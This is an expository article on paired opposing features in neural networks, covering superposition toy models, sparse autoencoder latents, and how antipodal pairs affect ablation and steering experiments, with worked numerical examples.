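# Paired opposing features in neural networks and what they imply for ablation and steering

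## Directions, dictionaries, ablation and steering

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, repeatedly find paired opposing features, which are two things a network represents in opposite directions along one line. They also find pairs of components that push an output in opposite ways, one raising the probability of a word and the other lowering it. These pairs may arise because the network saves space, because the analysis tool splits one signal in two, or because the components really do compete. The pairs matter because researchers test what a part of a network does by removing it (ablation) or by pushing the network's activations along a direction (steering), and either intervention may also affect the other member of the pair.

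### Activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes lists of numbers called activations. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin in *d*-dimensional space. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers successively update one vector per token, called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which act on one token at a time, each take this vector as input and add their output back to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Because the stream is a sum, the output of an early layer can influence any later one. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model often used in this literature, the vector has 2,304 entries.

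A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the notation of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each xᵢ is a feature's strength and Wᵢ is its direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) finds good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have directions, but cites counterexamples to the strong version, in which all of them do.

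A direction is only half of a line. An axis is the whole line through activation space, and its two directions are its poles. To compare directions, researchers use the dot product, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, and divide it by the lengths of both vectors. The result is the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. For example, the vector r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, has a cosine similarity of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 with (0.8, −0.6) and −1 with (−0.6, −0.8). Two features whose directions have a similarity near −1 form an antipodal pair.

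A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Nonlinear functions can filter out some of this interference. The simplest is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive values and zeroes negative ones, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0. If z measures position along an axis, a ReLU's output shows how far the input lies toward the positive pole but is zero for every input on the negative side.

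### Sparse autoencoders

When features outnumber dimensions, nobody can read them off the individual entries of the vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it as two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

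x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. For each dictionary entry, it takes the dot product of x with a stored direction, adds an offset and applies σ, which is a ReLU or a similar function. The result f is a long list of activations, nearly all of them zero. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each activation by that entry's own decoder direction and sums the results. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping f sparse. A dictionary entry is called a latent. Sharkey and colleagues note that people often use this word instead of "feature", which has come to refer to several ideas. It is essential here to distinguish the dictionary's latents from the model's own features.

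A dictionary of three latents might have decoder directions d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), d₂ = (−0.6, −0.8) and d₃ = (0.8, −0.6), and an encoder that uses the same directions with no offsets. For x = (2, 1), the three dot products are 2, −2 and 1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 1, and the decoder returns 2d₁ + d₃ = (1.2, 1.6) + (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1), a perfect reconstruction. Real SAEs reconstruct their inputs much less accurately. Li and Subramani used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents per layer, and on their prompts the share of variance left unexplained ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at a late one.

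Most SAEs forbid negative activations, as in this example, where −2 became 0. Classical sparse coding, the older method on which SAEs build, allowed coefficients of either sign (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). The restriction comes with the choice of σ. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) analyze three common choices: ReLU, JumpReLU (which zeroes everything below a threshold and passes the rest unchanged) and TopK (which keeps only the *k* largest entries). They show that each one amounts to a single step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm that requires the code to be sparse and nonnegative. A designer can drop the second requirement and keep the first.

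It still makes some sense to require latents to be non-negative. If a latent stands for "this text is in French", zero means that the property is absent, and it is hard to say what −3 would mean. The requirement is less suitable for properties that vary in two opposite directions. Wieciech and colleagues give the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", which a standard SAE has to represent with two latents. A signed latent, which can be positive or negative, could represent both. In the three-entry dictionary above, making the first latent signed would make the second redundant.

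### Ablation

Ablating part of a network means removing its contribution and running the rest of the model as usual. Any change in the output is evidence about what that part was doing.

Latent ablation sets one latent's activation to zero. In the example, zeroing the first latent changes the activations from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1) and the rebuilt vector from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). Zeroing the second latent changes nothing, since it was already at zero. In a real model, the SAE also leaves a reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Li and Subramani compute this error on the unablated input, add it back and hold it fixed, so that the only change comes from the latent. But e may contain some of the information the latent was supposed to capture, which is a real concern at layers where e holds half the variance.

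Directional ablation needs no dictionary. It takes a direction r of length 1 and removes the activation's whole component along it:

x' = x − (x·r)r

With x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so x' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Using −r gives the same answer because the two minus signs cancel. Directional ablation therefore removes the activation's component along the axis, whichever pole the activation lies toward. Latent ablation gives the same result for this x, but not for (0.2, −1.4), which lies toward the other pole. The first latent is inactive there, so ablating it changes nothing, while directional ablation again yields (0.8, −0.6).

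In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) used the method on sentiment. Radwan wrote roughly fifty short passages for each of nine emotional categories, averaged a model's activations within each category and took the line along which the nine averages spread the most. The sign of this axis is arbitrary, so someone has to decide afterwards which pole to call positive. Removing the axis at every layer and token lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. The classifier was separate from the models, and Radwan had fitted it to their unaltered activations. The drops therefore show how much of the readable sentiment lay on the axis, but they don't directly show how the models would have behaved without it.

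Researchers often remove a direction at every layer because later layers can otherwise write the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this reason for ablating one direction at all 80 layers of a model. The ablation reduced completions the paper classes as "derails" from 21 of 50 to 9 in one test and from 23 of 50 to 5 in another, so the direction accounted for most of the behavior but not all of it.

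Latent ablation and directional ablation both set a value to zero, but other replacement values are possible. Zero ablation of a whole component, such as an attention head, replaces its output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the average output over a reference set of inputs. If a head writes (2, 1) on the current prompt and (1, 1.5) on average, zero ablation leaves (0, 0) and mean ablation leaves (1, 1.5). Mean ablation can also be applied along a single direction. If activations average 0.5 along r, mean ablation of x = (2, 1) removes its component along r, leaving (0.8, −0.6), and then adds 0.5r to give (1.1, −0.2). According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference set and preserves whatever is constant.

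Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value and see no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. The same doubt applies to an axis with a feature at each end, because its neutral point, where neither feature is present, need not be zero.

The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter more in some cases than in others. In Li and Subramani's experiments, accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for attention heads and MLP blocks, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of single neurons. The appendix of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in image classifiers, which is perhaps surprising. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that hurts the model's performance least, instead of fixing it at zero or the mean.

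### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

x' = x + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength and sign of the shift. With x = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3, the result is (3.8, 3.4). With α = −3, it is (0.2, −1.4), the vector that lay toward the other pole in the ablation example. Directional ablation sets the component along v to zero whatever its starting value, whereas subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, and a large enough shift turns a positive component negative.

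Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. They collect examples that show a behavior and contrasting examples that do not, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose two positive examples give (4, 3) and (4, 5), with mean (4, 4), and two negative examples give (2, 0) and (0, 0), with mean (1, 0). Then v = (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). An SAE can also supply the vector. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steer with a latent's decoder direction.

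Where −v points depends on the contrasting examples used to compute v. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, pairs each prompt with one answer that shows the behavior and one that shows its reverse, then averages the differences, so −v points toward the reverse behavior. Wu and colleagues use the same formula but take the model's ordinary responses as negatives, so their −v points away from the concept and toward whatever the model normally writes.

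Steering also has side effects. Raj tested seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, Raj chose the strongest setting that lowered accuracy on three general benchmarks by no more than a fixed limit. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on new data, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points.

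Ablating a direction can have a large effect even when steering with it does not work. When Radwan added the sentiment axis back in at varying strengths, the output's sentiment changed accordingly in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen models, even though Qwen3-8B had shown the largest drop under ablation.

### Three meanings of "opposing"

Researchers use the language of opposition for three different situations, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

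Two features can share one axis in the network itself, pointing in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five synthetic features in two dimensions. At one level of sparsity, it placed the four most important features in two of these antipodal pairs and left the fifth out, although nothing about the features' content made them opposites.

**Two latents with opposite decoder directions**, like d₁ and d₂ above, are a property of the dictionary. Sun and colleagues found many such pairs among dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Such a pair might reflect two features of the network, or a single quantity that varies in both directions and that the dictionary had to split because its activations can't be negative.

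**Two units with opposite effects on an output.** Opposing units are neurons, latents or attention heads that push the same output in opposite ways. *Copy Suppression* (2023) analyzes an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The head's main role is to lower the scores of words that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. It attends to the earlier occurrence of a word and reduces the score that other components have raised. The head and those components act on the same token at the same time, which the latents d₁ and d₂ cannot do because x·d₁ and x·d₂ are never both positive.

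Opposing units need not write opposite vectors. Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream sets a word's score, and one unit adds (1, 0) to the stream while another adds (−0.5, 3). The units push the score in opposite directions, but the cosine similarity of their vectors is only about −0.16. Raj found that in real models, too, the cosine similarity between two behavior directions only modestly predicted how steering for one behavior affected the other.

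In ablation and steering experiments, researchers usually intervene on a single feature A and attribute any change in the model's output to A. If A has an opposing feature B, can they still attribute the change to A alone?

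## The view that opposite directions save space

The answer depends partly on why A and B share an axis. One explanation is that the network itself arranges them this way, because it can save a dimension by storing two features in opposite directions on one line. The best support for it comes from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which is small enough that a reader can check by hand how two features fit on one line.

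### The toy model

The input x is a list of *n* synthetic features, each of which is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses x into a vector h with only *m* entries, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, and b adds an adjustable offset, or bias, to each output. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x', with more weight on features the experimenters designate as important. The vector h corresponds to an activation vector in a real network, and the ReLU corresponds to the nonlinear step a later layer uses to read it.

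Without the ReLU, the model can do no better than principal component analysis, which keeps the *m* directions along which the inputs vary most. Elhage and colleagues explain this by writing the loss as two competing terms. Representing a feature lowers the loss, but every overlap between two directions adds interference proportional to (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². Because the overlap is squared, a negative overlap raises the loss as much as a positive one, and a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

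The ReLU changes the second term. If feature i alone is active, with value 1, its interference with feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². This is zero when the bias is zero and the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative. Two features can then point in opposite directions without interfering, as long as they are not active together.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p and is uniform on (0, 1) when active. The antipodal solution is W = (1, −1) with no bias, so h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

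If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.7 and the output is (0.7, 0), which is correct. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = −0.5 and the output is (0, 0.5), also correct. But if x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0), which is too low by 0.5 for both features. In general, when both are active, both outputs fall short by the smaller of the two values, and the squared error is 2·min(x₁, x₂)². The smaller of two independent uniform values has density 2(1 − t), so

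E[min(x₁, x₂)²] = ∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

Both features are active with probability p², which gives

expected loss of the pair = p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3

The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature, with W = (1, 0). The model then reproduces x₁ perfectly and has no information about x₂, so its best output for x₂ is a constant equal to the mean, p/2, which the bias can supply. The remaining loss is the variance of x₂:

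expected loss of storing one feature = E[x₂²] − (E[x₂])² = p/3 − p²/4

The pair has the lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.5 the advantage is small (0.083 against 0.104). At p = 0.1 the pair's loss is about nine times smaller (0.0033 against 0.0308), and at p = 0.01 it is about 99 times smaller. Adjusting the pair's weights and biases could only reduce its loss, so pairing beats a dedicated dimension whenever p is below 4/7, and possibly for some higher values.

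In a third possible arrangement, both features point in the same direction. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the two-feature model without biases and found that both weights can settle near 1/√2 when both features are important and often active. Both outputs are then (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the expected loss is again p/3 − p²/4, so this arrangement does not change the 4/7 threshold.

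The threshold depends on how the features are distributed. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider features that are either fully on, with probability p, or off. When both features in a pair are on, h is zero and the model misses both, so the pair's expected loss is 2p². Storing one feature and always outputting zero for the other has an expected loss of p, so pairing is better when p is below 1/2. If the model instead outputs the missing feature's mean, that loss falls to p − p² and the threshold to 1/3. Pairing is still much better for rare features under any of these assumptions.

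A pair has two weaknesses. The values 0.7 and 0.5 produce the same h as 0.2 and 0, so no later layer can tell the two cases apart. Reading a pair accurately also requires a nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. For their on/off features, a ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. A researcher who fits a linear probe could therefore conclude that a paired feature is poorly represented when the network can read it almost perfectly.

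### Which features training pairs up

The pair's whole loss, p²/3, comes from inputs on which both features are active. If two features never occur together, the pair has no loss, however common each feature is. We should therefore expect networks to pair such features.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with four features in two dimensions, divided into two sets of two. Training placed the two features of a set in opposite directions when only one could be active at a time, and at right angles when they were always active together. In a larger model with six features in three dimensions, divided into two sets of three co-occurring features, training often produced three pairs of opposite features, each with one feature from each set.

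Three pairs of co-occurring features could not all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the model placed the two features in each pair side by side. When the features were also active more often, each pair collapsed into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, and the model no longer represented the difference between the two features.

Anticorrelation can cause pairing but isn't necessary for it, since independent features also form pairs if they are rare enough. Correlations in real data are more complicated than in these experiments. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of model on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, so that each feature was most correlated with its neighbors. The model formed antipodal pairs when it had 6 to 10 dimensions, but when it had fewer than 6 it placed the features in a circle, as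 a linear model would. The change may have happened there because 12 features need at least 6 dimensions to fit as pairs.

A circle of 12 evenly spaced directions also contains six opposite pairs, like 12 and 6 on a clock face. In this arrangement, however, correlations in the data determine which features are opposite, and the ReLU is not needed. Finding near-opposite directions in a network is therefore not enough to show that the ReLU trick produced them.

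Prieto and colleagues then trained a model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, and the model compressed these lists to between 200 and 1,000 dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by topic. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. The clusters form because interference can be useful when features are correlated. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive overlap between their directions helps the model reconstruct both. Prieto and colleagues argue that real language models, which developers usually train with weight decay, look more like this model, with related features in clusters and the months of the year in a circle.

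### Packing in more than two features per dimension

To measure how much room a feature has, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature that the model ignores has D = 0.

They trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and varied how often the features were active. The average number of dimensions per feature did not fall smoothly as the features became rarer. It stayed near 1, then near 1/2 over a wide range, because training produced antipodal pairs throughout that range. Individual features clustered at several other values, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

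| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Cosine similarity between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 or −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | some positive, some negative |

Pairs persist over such a wide range because of a geometric limit. In *m* dimensions, at most 2*m* directions can be arranged so that no two have a positive overlap, and *m* antipodal pairs at right angles reach that limit. With more than two features per dimension, some overlaps must be positive, so the ReLU alone cannot remove all the interference from a single active feature. The model then needs negative biases to cut off the remaining interference, and these also reduce the true signal.

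The five-feature model described earlier forms two pairs when each feature is inactive on 80% of inputs, but stores all five features as a pentagon when each is inactive on 90%. In a version with equally important features, making one of them about 2.5 times rarer than the rest turned the pentagon back into two pairs and left the rare feature out. Pairs can also occur alongside other shapes. Seven features in three dimensions can form a pentagon in one plane and a pair at right angles to it, which uses 5 × 2/5 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions.

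Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that these shapes are at least partly peculiar to the toy model. There is some evidence for this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that replicated several of the experiments, found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and dropping features look quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a model with a quadratic objective in which many features share one large block of dimensions, whereas the ReLU model would form small separate shapes.

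### A recent replication

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, using three training runs for each setting. "Sparsity" here is the probability that a feature is inactive, or 1 − p. Bal counted a feature as dedicated if its dimensionality score was above 0.9. The shares were:

| Sparsity | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
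|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 and above | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 20 features, which all fit at right angles, every feature had its own dimension at every level of sparsity. In Bal's first attempt, 82% of features appeared to share dimensions at a sparsity of 0.99, but this was because the model had not been trained for long enough. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle. Raising the number of steps from 1,500 to 8,000 removed the effect. Researchers running other replications could easily mistake undertraining for superposition.

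The table supports the main prediction, since sharing replaces separate dimensions as features become rarer. It is less reliable for showing where the change begins. Twenty dimensions have room for only 20 features at right angles, yet a share of 1.00 would mean 160 dedicated features. Bal's formula does not scale Wᵢ to length 1 in the denominator, so a feature with almost no weight can score 1, as Bal points out with an example. The "dedicated" features must therefore include many that the model dropped or represented only in part. This may be why the change seems to come later in the more crowded models, although the paper's caption describes the opposite trend.

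With 160 features and a sparsity of 0.99, Bal found that each direction overlapped slightly with many others instead of forming a pair with one. Bal calls this diffuse sharing. The squared length of each direction averaged about 1.40, more than for a feature with its own dimension, so the model was representing all 160 features. This was true even though every feature scored about 0.08, which by Bal's rule would normally suggest that the model had dropped it.

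Diffuse sharing is probably a less separate regime than the score makes it seem, and it looks like a continuation of the sequence that runs from pairs to pentagons. Restoring the missing scaling in the formula raises the score from 0.08 to about 0.11 (0.08 × 1.40), close to the 0.125 each feature would get if 160 features shared 20 dimensions evenly. Pairs alone would have done much worse. Twenty pairs can hold 40 features, and outputting the mean for the other 120 would give a loss of 120 × (0.01/3 − 0.01²/4) ≈ 0.40, while the model's actual loss was 0.136.

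Opposing pairs did appear in a smaller model that Bal trained with 32 features of unequal importance in 8 dimensions. The model represented 22 of the features and dropped the other 10. At least three pairs of the represented features had cosine similarities of −0.999 or lower. Bal later used these pairs to test ablation and steering.

### Near-opposite directions in real models

In a large model, chance is easy to rule out as the explanation for any single pair of nearly opposite directions. The cosine similarities between random directions in *d* dimensions average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Among 16,000 random directions, the most nearly opposite to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about −0.08, so a similarity of −0.9 cannot be due to chance. It is much harder to say how common such pairs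 are and what produced them.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compared the decoder directions of SAEs trained on language models with random vectors. The similarities between trained directions were slightly more extreme, and the whole distribution was shifted toward positive values. This fits the clusters that Prieto and colleagues describe better than widespread pairing, but a histogram of all similarities is a weak test for pairs. A dictionary of 16,000 latents contains about 128 million pairs. Even if every latent had an exact opposite, only 8,000 of those pairs, or about one in 16,000, would be opposites.

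A better test is to find the most nearly opposite partner of each direction. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016) did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It compared AlexNet's filters, the weight patterns that its units match against an image, with random filters. In the first layer, the partners were far closer to opposite than those of random filters. The difference shrank steadily in deeper layers.

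These pairs are in the network's own weights, so no analysis tool can have created them, but they do not seem to save space. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering an image patch of 363 numbers, so the filters could all have been orthogonal. Shang and colleagues suggest that the network needs both the positive and the negative response along an axis. A ReLU unit passes only one of them, so it takes two units to carry both, which Shang and colleagues describe as redundancy.

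*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) also provides evidence from DINOv2, Meta's vision model. It trained an SAE on the model and compared the SAE's directions with random ones and with directions spread as evenly as possible. It reports a small but significant number of near-opposite pairs, including left against right and white against black. If the network had paired features because they rarely occur together, the geometry should closely follow how often features occur together, but the paper finds only a weak relationship. It also warns that this relationship might be a by-product of any method that reconstructs activations linearly.

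*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) proposes that overlaps between feature directions in language models reflect relations in meaning. If so, the overlaps are not a side effect of packing. This is a hypothesis about overlaps in general, not a count of opposite pairs, but it is another reason to be careful about inferring scarce space from a shared axis.

The rarity of many features also poses a difficulty for the space-saving view. Elhage and colleagues point out that many features in language models are extremely rare. A person with a modest public profile, for example, might come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. In the toy models, even features much more common than this are too rare to pair, and instead form pentagons or share dimensions more diffusely. If the toy models are a good guide, pairs in a language model should be most likely among fairly common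 features, especially ones that exclude each other. The antipodal latents that Sun and colleagues found do fire often, though the SAE itself may have produced those pairs.

The evidence that networks pair features *because* doing so saves space comes only from toy models, where researchers know every feature, can vary how often it occurs, and can watch the pairs form and dissolve. Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so none of these studies can measure what share of those features sit in antipodal pairs. None of the studies has changed a real model's width, or the frequency of its features, to test whether the number of pairs changes as the theory predicts.

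## The view that the pairs come from the dictionary

The opposite latents that researchers find in language models may come from the dictionary rather than from limited space in the network. The network might store one signed signal, which the dictionary splits into two latents because most SAEs forbid negative activations.

### One signal, two latents

Suppose a network stores a signed number s along a direction d by adding s·d to the residual stream. A non-negative SAE can represent s with two opposite latents, like d₁ and d₂ in the earlier three-latent dictionary, one for positive values of s and one for negative. Zhu and colleagues call this fragmentation.

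The pair results from non-negativity and sparsity together. With non-negativity alone, one latent could be enough. If s never falls below −5, a single latent with activation s + 5 is never negative, and the decoder's bias can subtract the extra 5d. But that latent would be active on almost every token, often with a large value, which SAE training penalizes.

Wieciech and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data with 128 known axes, each carrying a signed value on 5% of the examples. An SAE with 128 non-negative latents had a mean squared error of 0.0130, while SAEs with 256 non-negative latents or 128 signed latents each had an error of 0.0100. The smaller non-negative SAE tracked the positive values moderately well but failed on the negative ones, which were less common. When every axis is signed, a non-negative dictionary needs twice as many latents as a signed one.

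### Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues looked for pairs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. They gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. If latents 1 and 2 have an encoder similarity of −0.95 and a decoder similarity of −0.98, the product is 0.93, which is latent 1's score unless another latent gives a larger product. A latent that writes in the opposite direction but fires for unrelated reasons contributes almost nothing, since an encoder similarity of 0.05 and a decoder similarity of −0.98 give a product of only −0.05.

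Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, because the product of two positive similarities is positive. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

Latents that fired more often tended to score higher, and most of those that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also held in an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B and in TopK SAEs that the researchers trained on Gemma and GPT-2 Small. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan had already described nearly antipodal pairs that together reconstruct particular directions in the residual stream in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025).

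Some dense latents have no close opposite. At layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the scores of words that begin with a particular letter, and the antipodality scores of this group vary widely.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense latents are an artifact of SAE training. They took the subspace spanned by the dense latents at layer 25, removed it from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents instead, and the SAE trained on those activations had many more dense latents than the first. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

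This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the residual stream. The control isn't perfect, since dense latents probably account for more of the variance than the same number of rarely active ones. The experiment also can't show why the latents come in pairs, because removing a signal from the activations would eliminate its latents whether the SAE had used one or two to represent it.

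### Why two latents and never three

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves when an SAE should split a one-dimensional signal. The proof assumes a training loss equal to the squared reconstruction error plus 2λ times the sum of the activations, where the constant λ sets how strongly training favors small activations.

In one dimension, a decoder direction can only be +1 or −1. If two latents have the same direction, moving all of their activation to one of them changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. A third latent therefore never lowers the loss, even when the data contain a cluster of unusually large values. Dorrell had wondered whether such a cluster might need its own latent.

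Whether one latent is enough depends on the offset b, the value that the SAE outputs when no latent is active. If λ is very small, reconstruction is almost perfect, and training mainly has to minimize the total activation, which is the sum of |x − b| over the data. The value of b that minimizes this sum is the median. If every data point lies on one side of the median or exactly on it, one latent can represent them all. Otherwise the SAE needs two. Some small examples show how this works:

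| Signal on five tokens | Median | Total activation with b at the lowest value | Total activation with b at the median | Latents in the best solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| −2, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

The signal 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 is at its lowest value more than half the time, so its median is also its lowest value and one latent is enough. The signal 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 is above its lowest value most of the time. One latent could represent it, but splitting it at 2 reduces the total activation from 10 to 6. Dorrell summarizes the result as a threshold, where a signal gets one latent if it is active less than half the time and an opposite pair if it is active more often.

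"Active" here means above the lowest value, so the threshold is really about signals that vary in one direction. The signal −2, 0, 0, 0, 3 is zero on most tokens but takes both signs, and it needs two latents however rare its nonzero values are. This matters for the space-saving view. When a toy network stores two rare features as h = x₁ − x₂, the values of h look just like this. An SAE trained on h would find two opposite latents, each of which would match a real feature. **A pair of opposite latents can therefore look the same whether the network stores one signed quantity or two features packed onto one line.**

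The threshold of one half also follows from the penalty. Suppose a share q of the data is at the lowest value and a single latent represents the rest. The penalty makes each active value too small by λ. Since the SAE can adjust its offset freely, its errors must average to zero, so it overestimates the data at the lowest value by λ(1 − q)/q. Adding a latent lowers the loss only if some error exceeds λ, which happens when q is below 1/2. With λ = 0.1, the overestimate is 0.04 for q = 0.7 and 0.15 for q = 0.4, so only the signal with q = 0.4 gets a second latent.

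Dorrell confirmed the threshold in simulations. In one, the trained dictionary used only two of the ten latents available for a single dense signal. The theory also implies that neither latent in a pair should fire on more than half of tokens, because each covers only one side of the median. Dorrell notes that the dense latents in Gemma fit this prediction.

The theorem does not exactly fit those latents, because it assumes a penalty on the sum of activations, while the SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied limit how many latents fire. The latents also need not split a signal at its median. A pair still seems useful in a TopK SAE, because it can leave room for other latents when the signal is near the offset.

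The other gap is that real activations have many dimensions. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents became active, forming two opposite pairs. But if two signals vary at the same time, as dense signals in language models do, the data fill the plane, and a wide enough dictionary does best with a separate latent for every ray from the offset. The theorem explains why a single axis gets two latents, but not why an SAE keeps dense signals on separate axes.

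### Allowing negative activations

If non-negativity causes the split, SAEs with signed latents shouldn't need pairs. Citing Sun and colleagues, Dorrell reports that the dense pairs disappear in such SAEs, but gives no figures.

Zhu and colleagues designed a signed SAE called AbsTopK. It computes one number per latent, keeps the *k* numbers with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. A negative activation writes toward the latent's opposite pole. If the numbers are 2, −3, 0.5 and −0.2 and *k* is 2, an ordinary TopK SAE keeps 2 and 0.5, while AbsTopK keeps 2 and −3.

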